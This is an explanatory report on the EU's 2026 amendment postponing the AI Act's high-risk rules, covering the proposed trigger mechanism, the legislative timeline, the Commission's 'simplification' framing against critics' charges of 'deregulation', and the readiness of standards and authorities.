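# Simplification or deregulation? The dispute over delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

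## What did the AI Act require, and what did the Commission propose?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later, in stages. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to postpone the largest block of those duties, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, and to change some others. The Commission presented this as simplification. Consumer and digital rights groups called it deregulation, and much of industry said it did too little. The resulting law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

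### Risk tiers and the two routes into the high-risk class

The Act regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Eight bans have applied since February 2025. The 2026 amendments added a ninth, which has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

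High-risk systems, the next level down, are lawful only if they meet a list of requirements. Below them are "limited risk" systems, which have transparency duties: a chatbot's users must be told that they are talking to a machine, and companies that offer generative AI must mark its output as artificial. Everything else, such as a spam filter, counts as minimal risk and has almost no duties. The exception in the original Act was the AI literacy duty, which applied at every level. Every provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) and every deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own work) had to make sure that its staff understood the AI they worked with.

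The Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter. The duties in that chapter already applied when the Commission made its proposal, and the delay did not affect them.

A system can enter the high-risk class by two routes, and the route decides the date from which the rules bind.

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in more than one way. One is through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Software that sorts CVs for an employer, for example, is not part of any physical product, but it is high-risk because of the decision it feeds into. Article 6(3) exempts a system used in one of these areas if the provider itself concludes that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Under the original Act, the provider still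 had to document that assessment and register the system in a public EU database.

The other route to high-risk status is through Annex I, a list of EU laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Recital 20 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), restates the test for a component: the AI must be a safety component of such a product, and the product must be of a kind that requires assessment by an outside body. The rule is meant to cover, for example, an AI safety component in a surgical robot. An AI system that is itself such a product can qualify too. The Act mostly does not apply directly to products under the laws in Section B of Annex I, which cover civil aviation and some other sectors. Those laws are supposed to adopt the Act's requirements eventually.

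### What a provider of a high-risk system must do

Take the company that sells the CV-sorting software. Before it puts the product on the market it has to set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and keep that process running for as long as the product is in use. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, goes through the core requirements article by article:

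- The data used for training and testing must meet quality criteria, and the provider must look for biases in it (Article 10).
- Technical documentation must let an authority judge whether the system complies (Article 11).
- The system must keep records of its own operation (Article 12).
- The employer who buys it must get enough information to use it properly (Article 13).
- A person must be able to oversee it (Article 14).
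- It must be accurate, robust and secure against attack (Article 15).

The company also has organisational duties. It must have a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale, report serious incidents, and register the product in the EU database. The employer has lighter duties, chiefly to follow the instructions and put a competent person in charge of oversight.

Providers of nearly all Annex III systems check their own compliance with these requirements. Only biometric systems in that group, such as remote face recognition, can need an outside assessor. For an Annex I system, the AI requirements become part of whatever assessment the product law already prescribes, so the manufacturer of a surgical robot goes through one procedure that covers both sets of rules.

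The Act's requirements are broad. It requires a system to be "accurate", for example, but does not specify how accurate or by what test. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards written by the European standards bodies at the Commission's request, are meant to supply these details. A provider who follows one is presumed to comply with the law. The standards are voluntary, but a company that shows compliance in another way carries more of the legal risk. The Commission argued for delay on the grounds that both the standards and the national authorities that were to enforce the rules were behind schedule.

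*Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the original compliance dates as 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems.

### The omnibus and the package around it

In the EU, an omnibus is a bill that amends existing laws, usually several at once, to simplify them. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), published in November, lists the digital package as the seventh omnibus and gives the programme's aim as cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, and 35% for small and medium-sized enterprises.

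The bill at issue here, the Digital Omnibus on AI (or AI omnibus), was one of several parts of the package. As proposed, it amended the AI Act and, in minor ways, the EU's civil aviation rules. A separate omnibus bill on data and cybersecurity would have amended the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, and the rules on cookies. The package also included a bill on digital wallets for businesses and a strategy on access to data.

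People on all sides wrote about "the digital omnibus" without always separating the two omnibus bills. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by Maria Niestadt, an analyst at the European Parliament's research service, describes one example. Shortly before the Commission published its package, civil society groups and trade unions published an open letter defending both the privacy rules and the AI Act. A complaint about "the omnibus" may therefore be about data protection, and a reply that addresses one bill may be irrelevant to the other.

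### How the delay would have worked

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk rules until after a triggering event, with a deadline by which they would apply in any case, rather than setting a new fixed starting date.

The Commission proposed postponing the first three sections of Chapter III, the part of the Act on high-risk systems. These sections contain the classification rule, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. They would apply only after the Commission had formally decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance with Chapter III are available". Annex III systems would have to comply 6 months after that decision, and Annex I systems 12 months after it.

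The proposal also set deadlines in case the decision came late or never. The rules would apply to Annex III systems by 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems by 2 August 2028 at the latest, or earlier if the transition period after the decision ended first.

Some invented decision dates show how this plays out.

| If the Commission had decided on | Annex III rules start | Annex I rules start |
|---|---|---|
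| 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 June 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (deadline) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 (deadline) | 2 August 2028 (deadline) |
| never | 2 December 2027 (deadline) | 2 August 2028 (deadline) |

For Annex III, a Commission decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the CV-sorting company, because the six months following it would have ended after 2 December, when the rules were due to apply anyway. For Annex I, the equivalent cutoff was 2 August 2027. A decision between those two dates could still have brought the rules forward for the surgical robot, by two months at most, but not for the CV software.

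The length of the delay therefore depended on the Commission. It could have been at most 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I systems, and it could have been much shorter. If the proposal had become law unchanged on 27 July 2026 and the Commission had taken its decision the same day, Annex III systems would have had to comply in late January 2027, not quite six months after the original date, and Annex I systems at roughly their original date. This was never likely, given how late the standards were. The proposal is often described as "a delay of 16 months", but that was its upper limit.

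The bill would have removed the old deadlines, and a Commission decision could only have made the rules start before the final deadline. If the Commission had done nothing, companies would have got the longest delay. Cuatrecasas wrongly described the mechanism as a power for the Commission to extend the old deadlines by 6 or 12 months.

The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides from a December 2025 briefing for national delegations, explains why the Commission proposed a trigger. The original timetable had set dates without regard to how long the preparations would take, and the Commission did not want to repeat that mistake. Tying the rules to the support tools would give companies something to work with when the duties began, and the deadlines would prevent an indefinite delay.

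The bill contained no test for how much support would have been "adequate". Under one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, the measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself) and Commission guidelines. In its slides, the Commission pointed to its own requests for standards as the list of topics on which companies needed help, and said it was preparing guidelines to cover the topics where standards were most delayed. On that reading, the Commission could have started the clocks before all the standards were finished. The decision was the Commission's alone, and the bill set no deadline for it.

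### The other proposed changes

The delay got most of the attention, but the bill had more than thirty numbered amendments to the Act. Leaving out small technical corrections, it would also have made these changes:

- AI literacy: the Commission and the member states would encourage providers and deployers to train staff, who would no longer have a duty to do so.
- Registration: providers who judged their Annex III system not to be high-risk would no longer enter it in the EU database.
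- Sensitive data: providers and deployers of any AI system or model could, under safeguards, process data on matters such as health or ethnicity to find and correct bias.
- Small mid-caps: companies just above the size limit for small and medium-sized enterprises would get simplified documentation and lower caps on fines.
- Quality management: the simplified system open to micro-enterprises would become available to all small and medium-sized enterprises.
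- Monitoring after sale: the Commission would issue guidance in place of a binding template for the monitoring plan.
- Supervision: the AI Office, a part of the Commission, would take over many systems built on general-purpose models, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines.
- Testing: providers could try out more kinds of high-risk system in real conditions, and the AI Office could run an EU-level "sandbox", a supervised test environment.
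- Marking of AI-generated content: generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 would have until 2 February 2027 to comply.
- Grandfathering: if one unit of a high-risk system was on the market before the rules applied, later units of the same type and model would be exempt too, as long as the design stayed the same.
- Assessment bodies: organisations that want to assess AI under both the Act and a product law could make a single application.
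- Codes of practice: the Commission would lose its power to make certain voluntary codes binding across the EU.
- Fundamental rights bodies: equality bodies and similar authorities would request a company's documents through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

### From proposal to law

A Commission proposal has no legal force. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, which governs most EU laws, the European Parliament and the Council must adopt the same text. EU citizens elect the Parliament's members, while the Council consists of ministers from the 27 national governments. In the Parliament, committees draft amendments before the full chamber votes on a negotiating mandate. The committees for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) handled the AI omnibus jointly. The governments in the Council agree on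 their own mandate. Negotiators from both institutions then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in a trilogue, to try to agree on a common text. If they succeed, the Parliament and the Council each vote on it, and the law appears in the EU's Official Journal.

The amendment passed quickly for a bill of this kind. The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 13 March 2026 and the Parliament on 26 March, according to Niestadt's online summary of the file. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, which the Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The Official Journal published the amendment on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Lawmakers hurried because the old date of 2 August 2026 still applied until the amendment became law. If negotiations had failed,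 companies would have been bound by rules that the Commission itself had called unready.

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union dropped the trigger because both wanted dates that companies could plan around. They turned the two deadlines into fixed starting dates, 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which a Commission decision can no longer bring forward. The rules are therefore delayed by the maximum the Commission had proposed, which is 16 months for the CV-sorting software and 12 for the surgical robot.

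## What did Virkkunen say, and what did her critics mean by deregulation?

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025. That day Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, told reporters in Brussels: "This is not about backing down from the rules." She said the delay would ensure that standards, specifications and guidelines were in place before the high-risk rules applied. The same day, Agustín Reyna, the head of the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), said that the proposal "can only be read as deregulation", as Armangau reported in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

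Virkkunen was defending one measure, the postponement of the high-risk rules, while Reyna was judging the Commission's broader digital plans, which included changes to privacy law.

Virkkunen's claim is better known as the statement that the delay is "not a step back" from Europe's AI safeguards. That wording is the reporter's paraphrase in *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, a report by the Turkish public broadcaster TRT. The words the report quotes directly are about "backing down from the rules". She made the remark at a press conference on 19 November 2025, though copies of the report saved in 2026 can make it look more recent. The report also incorrectly dates the AI Act's approval to "earlier this year", when the EU adopted it in 2024.

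"Rules" can mean the text of the law, while "safeguards" suggests the protection people actually have. If the EU keeps every requirement for CV-sorting software but starts them 16 months later, it has not backed down from the text of the law. But a job applicant rejected by the software during the delay has less protection than they would have had under the original timetable.

### From not ruling out a delay to proposing one

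Virkkunen had raised the possibility of a delay five months earlier, on 6 June 2025, when she told EU digital ministers in Luxembourg that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". The Azerbaijani news agency Report took the quotation from Politico for its article *EU could postpone flagship AI rules, tech chief says* (2025). At the same meeting, Poland, which held the Council's rotating presidency, promoted a "stop-the-clock" mechanism to pause or postpone parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*.

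Governments disagreed about a delay. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* that Czechia proposed a two-year delay and that Germany was open to an extension. Spain warned that simplification must not lead to deregulation. So the argument over the two words began well before there was a bill, and campaigners were not the only ones worried about where simplification might lead.

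IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that the Commission kept to its timetable over the summer. Virkkunen herself then came out against a delay and insisted that standards be ready and national authorities be in place, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, an undated article that seems to be from September 2025.

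On 22 September Yvo Volman, a Commission director, told the Parliament's civil liberties committee that there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act". Kroet, in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, treated this as a refusal to stop the clock, but Volman ruled out only a moratorium on the whole Act. His statement is therefore compatible with postponing "some parts", which Virkkunen had floated in June and the Commission proposed in November. Virkkunen's opposition to a delay is harder to reconcile with that proposal.

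In early November the Commission confirmed that "a reflection" on possible delays was "still ongoing" (Anadolu Agency, *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure*, 2025). On 11 November, in an interview at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, Virkkunen said the Commission was looking for ways to give industry legal certainty while the technical standards were missing. She declined to say whether that would include a formal pause, and said the Commission remained "very committed to the main principles" of the law (Kroet, *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty*).

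In that interview, Virkkunen said the standards "need to be ready one year before the next phase". That phase was due in August 2026, so by her measure the standards had been late since August 2025. If MLex's article does date from September, she was opposing a delay after her own condition for one had been met.

A charitable explanation is that Virkkunen did not want to promise extra time because doing so would take the pressure off the people writing the standards. MLex's headline describes her as spurring them on. Alternatively, the Commission may have changed its mind. Businesses and the US government were pressing for softer rules, though the Commission repeatedly denied giving in to outside pressure. The public statements do not show which explanation is right.

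Virkkunen was already making the same argument before the launch. In June, in Lisbon and at the November press conference, she tied the timing of the rules to the tools that companies would need to follow them. However, her proposal allowed only six months after the Commission's decision for CV-sorting software, where she had spoken of a year.

At the launch, Virkkunen also spoke more broadly about EU digital law. She told reporters that "our rules should not be a burden but the added value" and called for immediate steps to "get rid of regulatory clutter" (Inayatullah, 2025, *EU proposes softening AI and data privacy regulations*). This was an argument for removing rules altogether, whereas the missing standards were a reason to give companies time or guidance until they could find out how to comply. The package relied on both arguments, and defending the delay does not automatically justify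 removing the duties the Commission wanted to drop.

### No repetition in early 2026

Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification 'omnibus'* reported that Virkkunen discussed the package with the Parliament's industry committee on 3 December 2025. She spoke about European AI rules several times over the following months, while the Parliament worked on the bill, but her published interviews and appearances from January to March 2026 do not seem to repeat the November line about the delay.

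The nearest occasion was a panel at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January. Aiman Ezzat, the chief executive of the French IT company Capgemini, complained that the EU was regulating AI "a bit too early" and too comprehensively. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Is Europe's Tech Sovereignty Feasible?* (2026), Virkkunen replied that without an early European law the member states would have started writing their own, and that one law was better than 27. She added that most uses of AI carry little or no risk and that the Act concentrates its rules on the riskier ones. When she brought up the November package, she described the half on data, which merged four laws into one.

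The moderator, the economist Jeromin Zettelmeyer, asked whether the EU should let companies develop AI freely and step in when something goes wrong. He observed in passing that the simplification then under way instead kept to the EU's traditional approach of setting requirements in advance. His observation helps Virkkunen's case and fairly describes the AI omnibus, under which a provider would still eventually have had to meet the requirements before selling a high-risk system.

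Her other remarks that month were more general. She told Reuters that the Commission wanted "to make Europe faster, easier and simpler for the businesses" (Dastin, 2026, *EU's Virkkunen says rule of law makes it reliable investment partner*). A few days later she told Euronews that "Europeans are very committed to our rules" (Grobe, 2026, *EU Commissioner Virkkunen urges US to respect EU digital rules*). That interview was about the EU's quarrel with the United States over digital law and its investigation of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X.

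In February she went to New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit. NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored* (2026) quotes her as saying that AI systems whose decisions deeply affect people's lives "must meet strict standards and be tested before entering the market". She also said that companies would have to label all AI-generated content from August. Both remarks broadly fitted the law as it then stood, but neither remark mentioned that her own proposal would change the dates for the strict standards and, for existing generative systems, the date for marking output.

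In March the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, gave its opinion on the two omnibus bills. The European Commission's written reply, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), came from Virkkunen's department and described the bills' aim as reducing administrative burdens "while upholding fundamental rights, innovation, and competitiveness". It restates the Commission's general position and contains her November argument only in its most general form.

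Virkkunen came closest to repeating the line herself on 7 May, when the negotiators reached their deal. In the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), she said the new rules would make it easier to innovate "without lowering the bar on safety". This assurance about the level of safety under the whole agreement was a larger claim than the one she made in November, when she explained why one set of rules should start later.

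### What the Commission meant by simplification

A Commission official answered the charge of deregulation at a briefing on the day of the launch. "Simplification is not deregulation," the official said, according to a Reuters quotation in To Vima's *EU Delays 'High Risk' AI Rules to 2027 After Tech Pushback*. The official said simplification meant "taking a critical look at our regulatory landscape". That definition is vague, because a critical look at a law can end in a shorter form or in the law's repeal.

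In the questions and answers accompanying its *Digital Package*, the European Commission described its method as simplifying rules, streamlining procedures, offering one-stop solutions and removing overlapping or outdated provisions. It promised to do this "without compromising the protection of European citizens' and businesses' rights". Simplification in this sense must give companies less to do while keeping people as well protected as before.

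On the first condition, the European Commission estimated in its press release, *Simpler EU digital rules and new digital wallets to save billions*, that the simplification measures would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Among the AI measures, it expected the relief for smaller companies to save at least €225 million a year. On the second condition, it gave an assurance that Europe's "highest standards" would remain.

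Because of that imbalance, an estimate of savings doesn't show whether officials found a cheaper way to provide the same protection or stopped providing it. If the EU abolishes a duty, companies save everything they would have spent on it, so the most drastic change to a rule can also produce the largest saving.

In the questions and answers, the Commission put the postponement of the high-risk rules under a heading about linking the start of the rules to the availability of support, separate from its list headed "Introducing simplification". That list did include the change to the AI literacy duty, which the Commission justified by calling the duty on companies "unspecified".

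The Commission's own classification weakens two common defences of the bill. Its document classed the delay as a change of timetable, so people who call it a simplification go further than the Commission did there. The Commission also used "simplification" for a change that turned a legal duty on companies into encouragement, which weakens the claim that simplification left companies' duties alone. The Commission could reply, perhaps rightly, that a duty too vague to follow protects nobody. But that is an argument for removing the duty, and most people would call removing duties deregulation.

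### What the critics objected to

Reyna said consumers "were promised simplification to support the European economy", and he wanted lawmakers to make compliance easier for the benefit of both companies and consumers. He called the proposal deregulation because he thought it cut consumer rights and would give almost all the gains to Big Tech. These complaints are separate, since a change could help only large companies without reducing consumers' rights, or the reverse. The AI omnibus gave some relief specifically to smaller companies, so the complaint about Big Tech does not fit every part of the bill.

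Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns for financial regulation in the public interest, called the Commission's approach a strategy to "deregulate to accelerate". He predicted that consumers would be harmed, for instance when a biased model refuses them a loan. Deregulation in this sense means that the EU deliberately accepts weaker protection in the hope of faster AI development. The Commission agreed that it wanted more innovation but denied that people would be less protected as a result.

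European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups, called the package "a massive reopening of the EU's core digital protections" and warned that AI systems could exempt themselves from basic rules. The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies but some warn of 'biggest attack'* (2025) presents this risk as a consequence of the delay, but a later starting date does not let anyone decide that a system is exempt.

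The warning fits the proposed change to registration much better. The omnibus would have ended public registration for systems that their own providers judge not to be high-risk. If EDRi meant this change, it was right to see a loss of scrutiny, but the law let providers exempt their own systems before the Commission proposed changing it.

In a later statement, *AI Omnibus deal*, EDRi argued that the Commission should have responded to the delays with guidance, resources, enforcement and timely standards, rather than reopening a law whose most important safeguards did not yet apply. This argument answers Virkkunen more directly than the charge about Big Tech does. EDRi accepted that companies needed support tools but disputed that their absence was a reason to change the law.

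Other groups had distinguished simplification from deregulation before the bill existed. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) titled its submission to the Commission's consultation *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation*. It asked the Commission to uphold the Act's transparency requirements and enforce its existing reporting requirements. Liberties treated deregulation as something that can happen to particular articles of a law, which makes the charge easier to check than a general complaint about the Commission's direction. The civil society groups' open letter of November 2025 was broader because it also defended the privacy rules.

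Michael O'Flaherty, the human rights commissioner of the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), made a similar distinction at the Web Summit. He did not object to joining up several laws more efficiently, but he warned that lawmakers might discard the laws' "core protective elements" under pressure from the technology lobby.

Max Schrems, the founder of the Austrian privacy group noyb, made the harshest statement of the day, calling the package "the biggest attack on Europeans' digital rights in years". People often quote this in discussions of the AI omnibus, but it comes from a privacy campaigner and is weak evidence about the delay to the high-risk rules.

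Members of the Parliament's civil liberties committee soon made the same charge, speaking of a "deregulation initiative", according to heise online's *Digital "Omnibus"*. In February 2026 AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, gave perhaps the clearest account of what the critics meant. It accused the Commission of weakening existing standards while presenting the changes as purely technical, and demanded that the existing level of protection not be lowered. By that standard, a change is deregulation if it lowers protection, whatever it saves, and is otherwise acceptable.

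### Two definitions and a test

The Commission used "simplification" to mean reducing the cost and effort of complying with a law while preserving the protection it gives. The critics used "deregulation" to mean reducing that protection, whether by removing a duty, weakening it, postponing it or making it harder for outsiders to check.

Both sides said they wanted to keep people protected, and several of the critics accepted that compliance could be easier. They disagreed about whether the proposal preserved protection, which depends on the individual amendments. Later, some critics stopped distinguishing simplification from deregulation. Naranjo, writing for Liberties in *The AI Omnibus* in June 2026, treated "reduce administrative burdens" as the Commission's jargon for deregulation. That goes too far, because replacing two applications with one reduces the burden without necessarily reducing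 anyone's protection.

The critics' definition of deregulation is also difficult to apply because it depends on the starting point. The high-risk rules did not yet apply in November 2025, so postponing them took away a protection that people had been promised but did not yet have. Virkkunen could argue that the rules would have protected few people on the original date if companies could not follow them and authorities could not enforce them. How much protection people lost through the delay therefore depends partly on how ready companies and authorities were.

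*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the Parliament's internal market committee, separates administrative simplification from a "more substantive recalibration of safeguards", which suggests that the package did more than reduce paperwork. Agence Europe used a stronger word in the title of its article, *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of "deregulation"*. It reported that, according to the study, the changes tended to weaken EU standards on data protection and on the supervision of AI.

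Neither side offered a way to sort the amendments one by one. The five questions below, which come from neither side, can be asked about any change in the law. The examples are invented and involve the company that sells CV-sorting software.

1. Does it alter what must be done? If the company no longer had to look for bias in its training data, the answer would be yes. If it could report the same findings on one form instead of three, the answer would be no.
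2. Does it alter who must do it? Lawmakers could keep a duty in full and exempt every company below a certain size, or hand the task to a public body.
3. Does it alter when it must be done? A later date leaves the wording of the duty intact, but applicants whom the software rejects before that date cannot rely on it.
4. Does it alter what outsiders can see? Journalists, researchers and rejected applicants can hardly challenge a system if they do not know that it exists.
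5. Does it alter who enforces it? A new authority may have more staff and expertise than the old one, or it may be further from the people affected and slower to act.

A change is simplification by either side's definition if it lowers companies' costs and the answer to all five questions is no. A yes to any of them means the change goes beyond paperwork. The next step is then to ask whether people end up with more protection or less, because adding a duty, bringing a date forward or giving a regulator more power would also produce a yes.

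## Were the standards and authorities really not ready?

On 2 August 2026, when the rules for CV-sorting software were originally due to start, there was no standard companies could follow to be presumed compliant with the AI Act. The European standards bodies had published their first one a few weeks earlier, but the Commission had not yet approved it. Virkkunen was right that the standards were not ready, though the Commission had helped set the timetable that failed. It is harder to say whether companies needed the standards to comply.

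### How a standard gets legal force

The Commission begins with a formal request listing the parts of the law it wants standards to cover. For the AI Act, it sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the later steps as an "enquiry" (a public consultation in which the national bodies also vote), a final vote, publication, and citation in the EU's Official Journal.

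A company gets no legal benefit from following a standard until the European Commission cites that standard in the Official Journal. The Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and had opened an inquiry into the transparency of the drafting. Once CEN and CENELEC finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if it passes, publishes the reference.

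The presumption of compliance takes effect once a standard is cited. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes this presumption as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator suspects that the CV-sorting software is biased. If the company followed a cited standard on bias, the regulator has to show that the software breaks the law anyway. If there is no such standard, the company has to persuade the regulator that its own method was good enough.

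According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A company that follows a standard on record-keeping, for example, is not presumed to have accurate software.

### The deadlines

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. In the second quarter of 2025 the Commission replaced the request with a new one, due in August 2026. These dates come from *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a presentation JTC 21 gave to national delegations in September 2025. At that point the committee expected its first mature drafts by the end of the year and its first finished standards in the second half of 2026.

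The standards bodies' new deadline was already too late, because it fell in the month when the high-risk rules were due to start and the Commission could begin its review only after the bodies had finished. Unless they delivered well ahead of schedule, no company could have had a cited standard on the first day. The Commission still publicly kept to the original timetable through the summer of 2025.

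JTC 21 said the standards were late because they were technically complex and had no precedent, the many participants needed time to agree, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, two months before the first deadline, and found faults in how detailed the technical requirements were and in how the standards fitted together. Companies could not simply use ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, because the Commission had concluded that its concept of risk differed from the Act's and that it served a different purpose.

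*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures that the two standards bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version. Even with these measures, they aimed only for the last quarter of 2026. So a month before the Commission proposed the delay, the people writing the standards did not expect to have the set ready by 2 August. That is good evidence for Virkkunen's case from outside the Commission.

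The Commission confirmed in its reply to the European Ombudsman that it had not cited any standards for the AI Act. The Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* dates the reply to 12 February 2026, while the Parliament was working on the bill. The most advanced draft standard covered quality management, and its enquiry had ended on 22 January, as Adam Leon Smith noted in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

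That draft became EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard mainly helps a provider show that it meets Article 17, which concerns how the company organises its work, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything." Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's government portal on standards, lists standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment as still in development in July.

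### The guidelines and the national authorities

The Commission also missed a deadline of its own. Article 6(5) of the Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, with practical examples. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 June, less than six weeks before the rules were originally due to start.

Some companies needed these guidelines more than they needed any standard. A program that ranks job applicants is plainly high-risk, but one that only copies details from each CV into a table for a recruiter to read might be exempt under Article 6(3). Its provider has to decide whether the task is narrow enough to qualify, and if it wrongly claims the exemption, it breaks every requirement for high-risk systems. The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the other high-risk classification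 rules but not Article 6(5), so the Commission must still issue the guidelines.

The member states were late as well. By 2 August 2025, each had to name at least one authority to supervise the market and one to approve the outside bodies that assess some high-risk systems. Niestadt reports that the Commission's consultations found delays in naming both the authorities and the assessment bodies. Recital 40 of the adopted law also gives the lack of authorities as a reason for the new dates, but it does not give the number of countries that were late. The law also gave governments another year, until 2 August 2027, to open their "sandboxes" for supervised testing.

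A missing authority causes a different problem from a missing standard. If the CV-sorting company's country has no regulator, the company has nobody to ask for advice and little reason to fear a fine, but it can still assess its own software and sell it. The lack of authorities shows that enforcement would have been weak in August 2026, not that companies like this one were unable to comply.

The maker of the surgical robot had more reason to worry, because it needs an outside assessor. Lawmakers had a remedy for this other than delaying the rules. The adopted law confirms that assessors already approved under a product law can, under certain conditions, also check the AI requirements, and it gives them until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

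### Could companies have complied anyway?

Some argue that companies could not comply without the standards. The Act requires a company that sells CV-sorting software to examine its data for bias, but it does not specify which groups of applicants to compare or how large a difference is acceptable. The company can choose a method and document it, but a regulator may later reject that method, or a standard published a year later may require a different one. The company would then have to pay for the same work twice. A small company may decide not to sell the product at all.

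The adopted law treats the lack of readiness mostly as a problem of cost. Recital 2 describes a compliance burden "heavier than expected", and recital 40 warns of a significant rise in implementation costs. Recital 40 adds that the late tools "jeopardise" the start of the rules, but neither recital states that companies could not comply without them.

Standards are also voluntary, so the duties could have started without them. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much could have gone ahead. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four people with a background in AI then sorted these by whether they dealt directly with an AI-specific risk, prescribed a process, or called for a document. Only a minority dealt directly with an AI-specific risk. One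 of the others requires the provider to put its name and contact details in the instructions, which it can do without a technical standard.

Schnitzer and colleagues do not themselves conclude that the rules could have started on time, and they describe organisations as uncertain while the standards are missing. This kind of count also gives the duty to provide contact details the same weight as the duty to make the system accurate. Even if only a few requirements need an agreed test, they may account for most of the difficulty.

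Calling the standards "voluntary" is also misleading for some companies. Certain product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product is a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Otherwise it must pay an outside assessor. Providers of biometric systems face a similar rule. A missing standard therefore has a definite legal consequence for these companies, but not for the CV-sorting company.

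The Commission answers the point about voluntary standards by saying that they provide legal certainty and reduce the risk of legal challenges. That is a good reason to want standards, but a weaker reason to postpone duties that companies could have met without them, such as keeping technical documentation or giving the employer proper instructions. Lawmakers could have started those duties on time and delayed only the requirements that depend on technical tests, but they postponed all of them.

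Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to adopt common specifications in place of the missing standards, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was "not planning to develop common specifications" at that stage. It preferred standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

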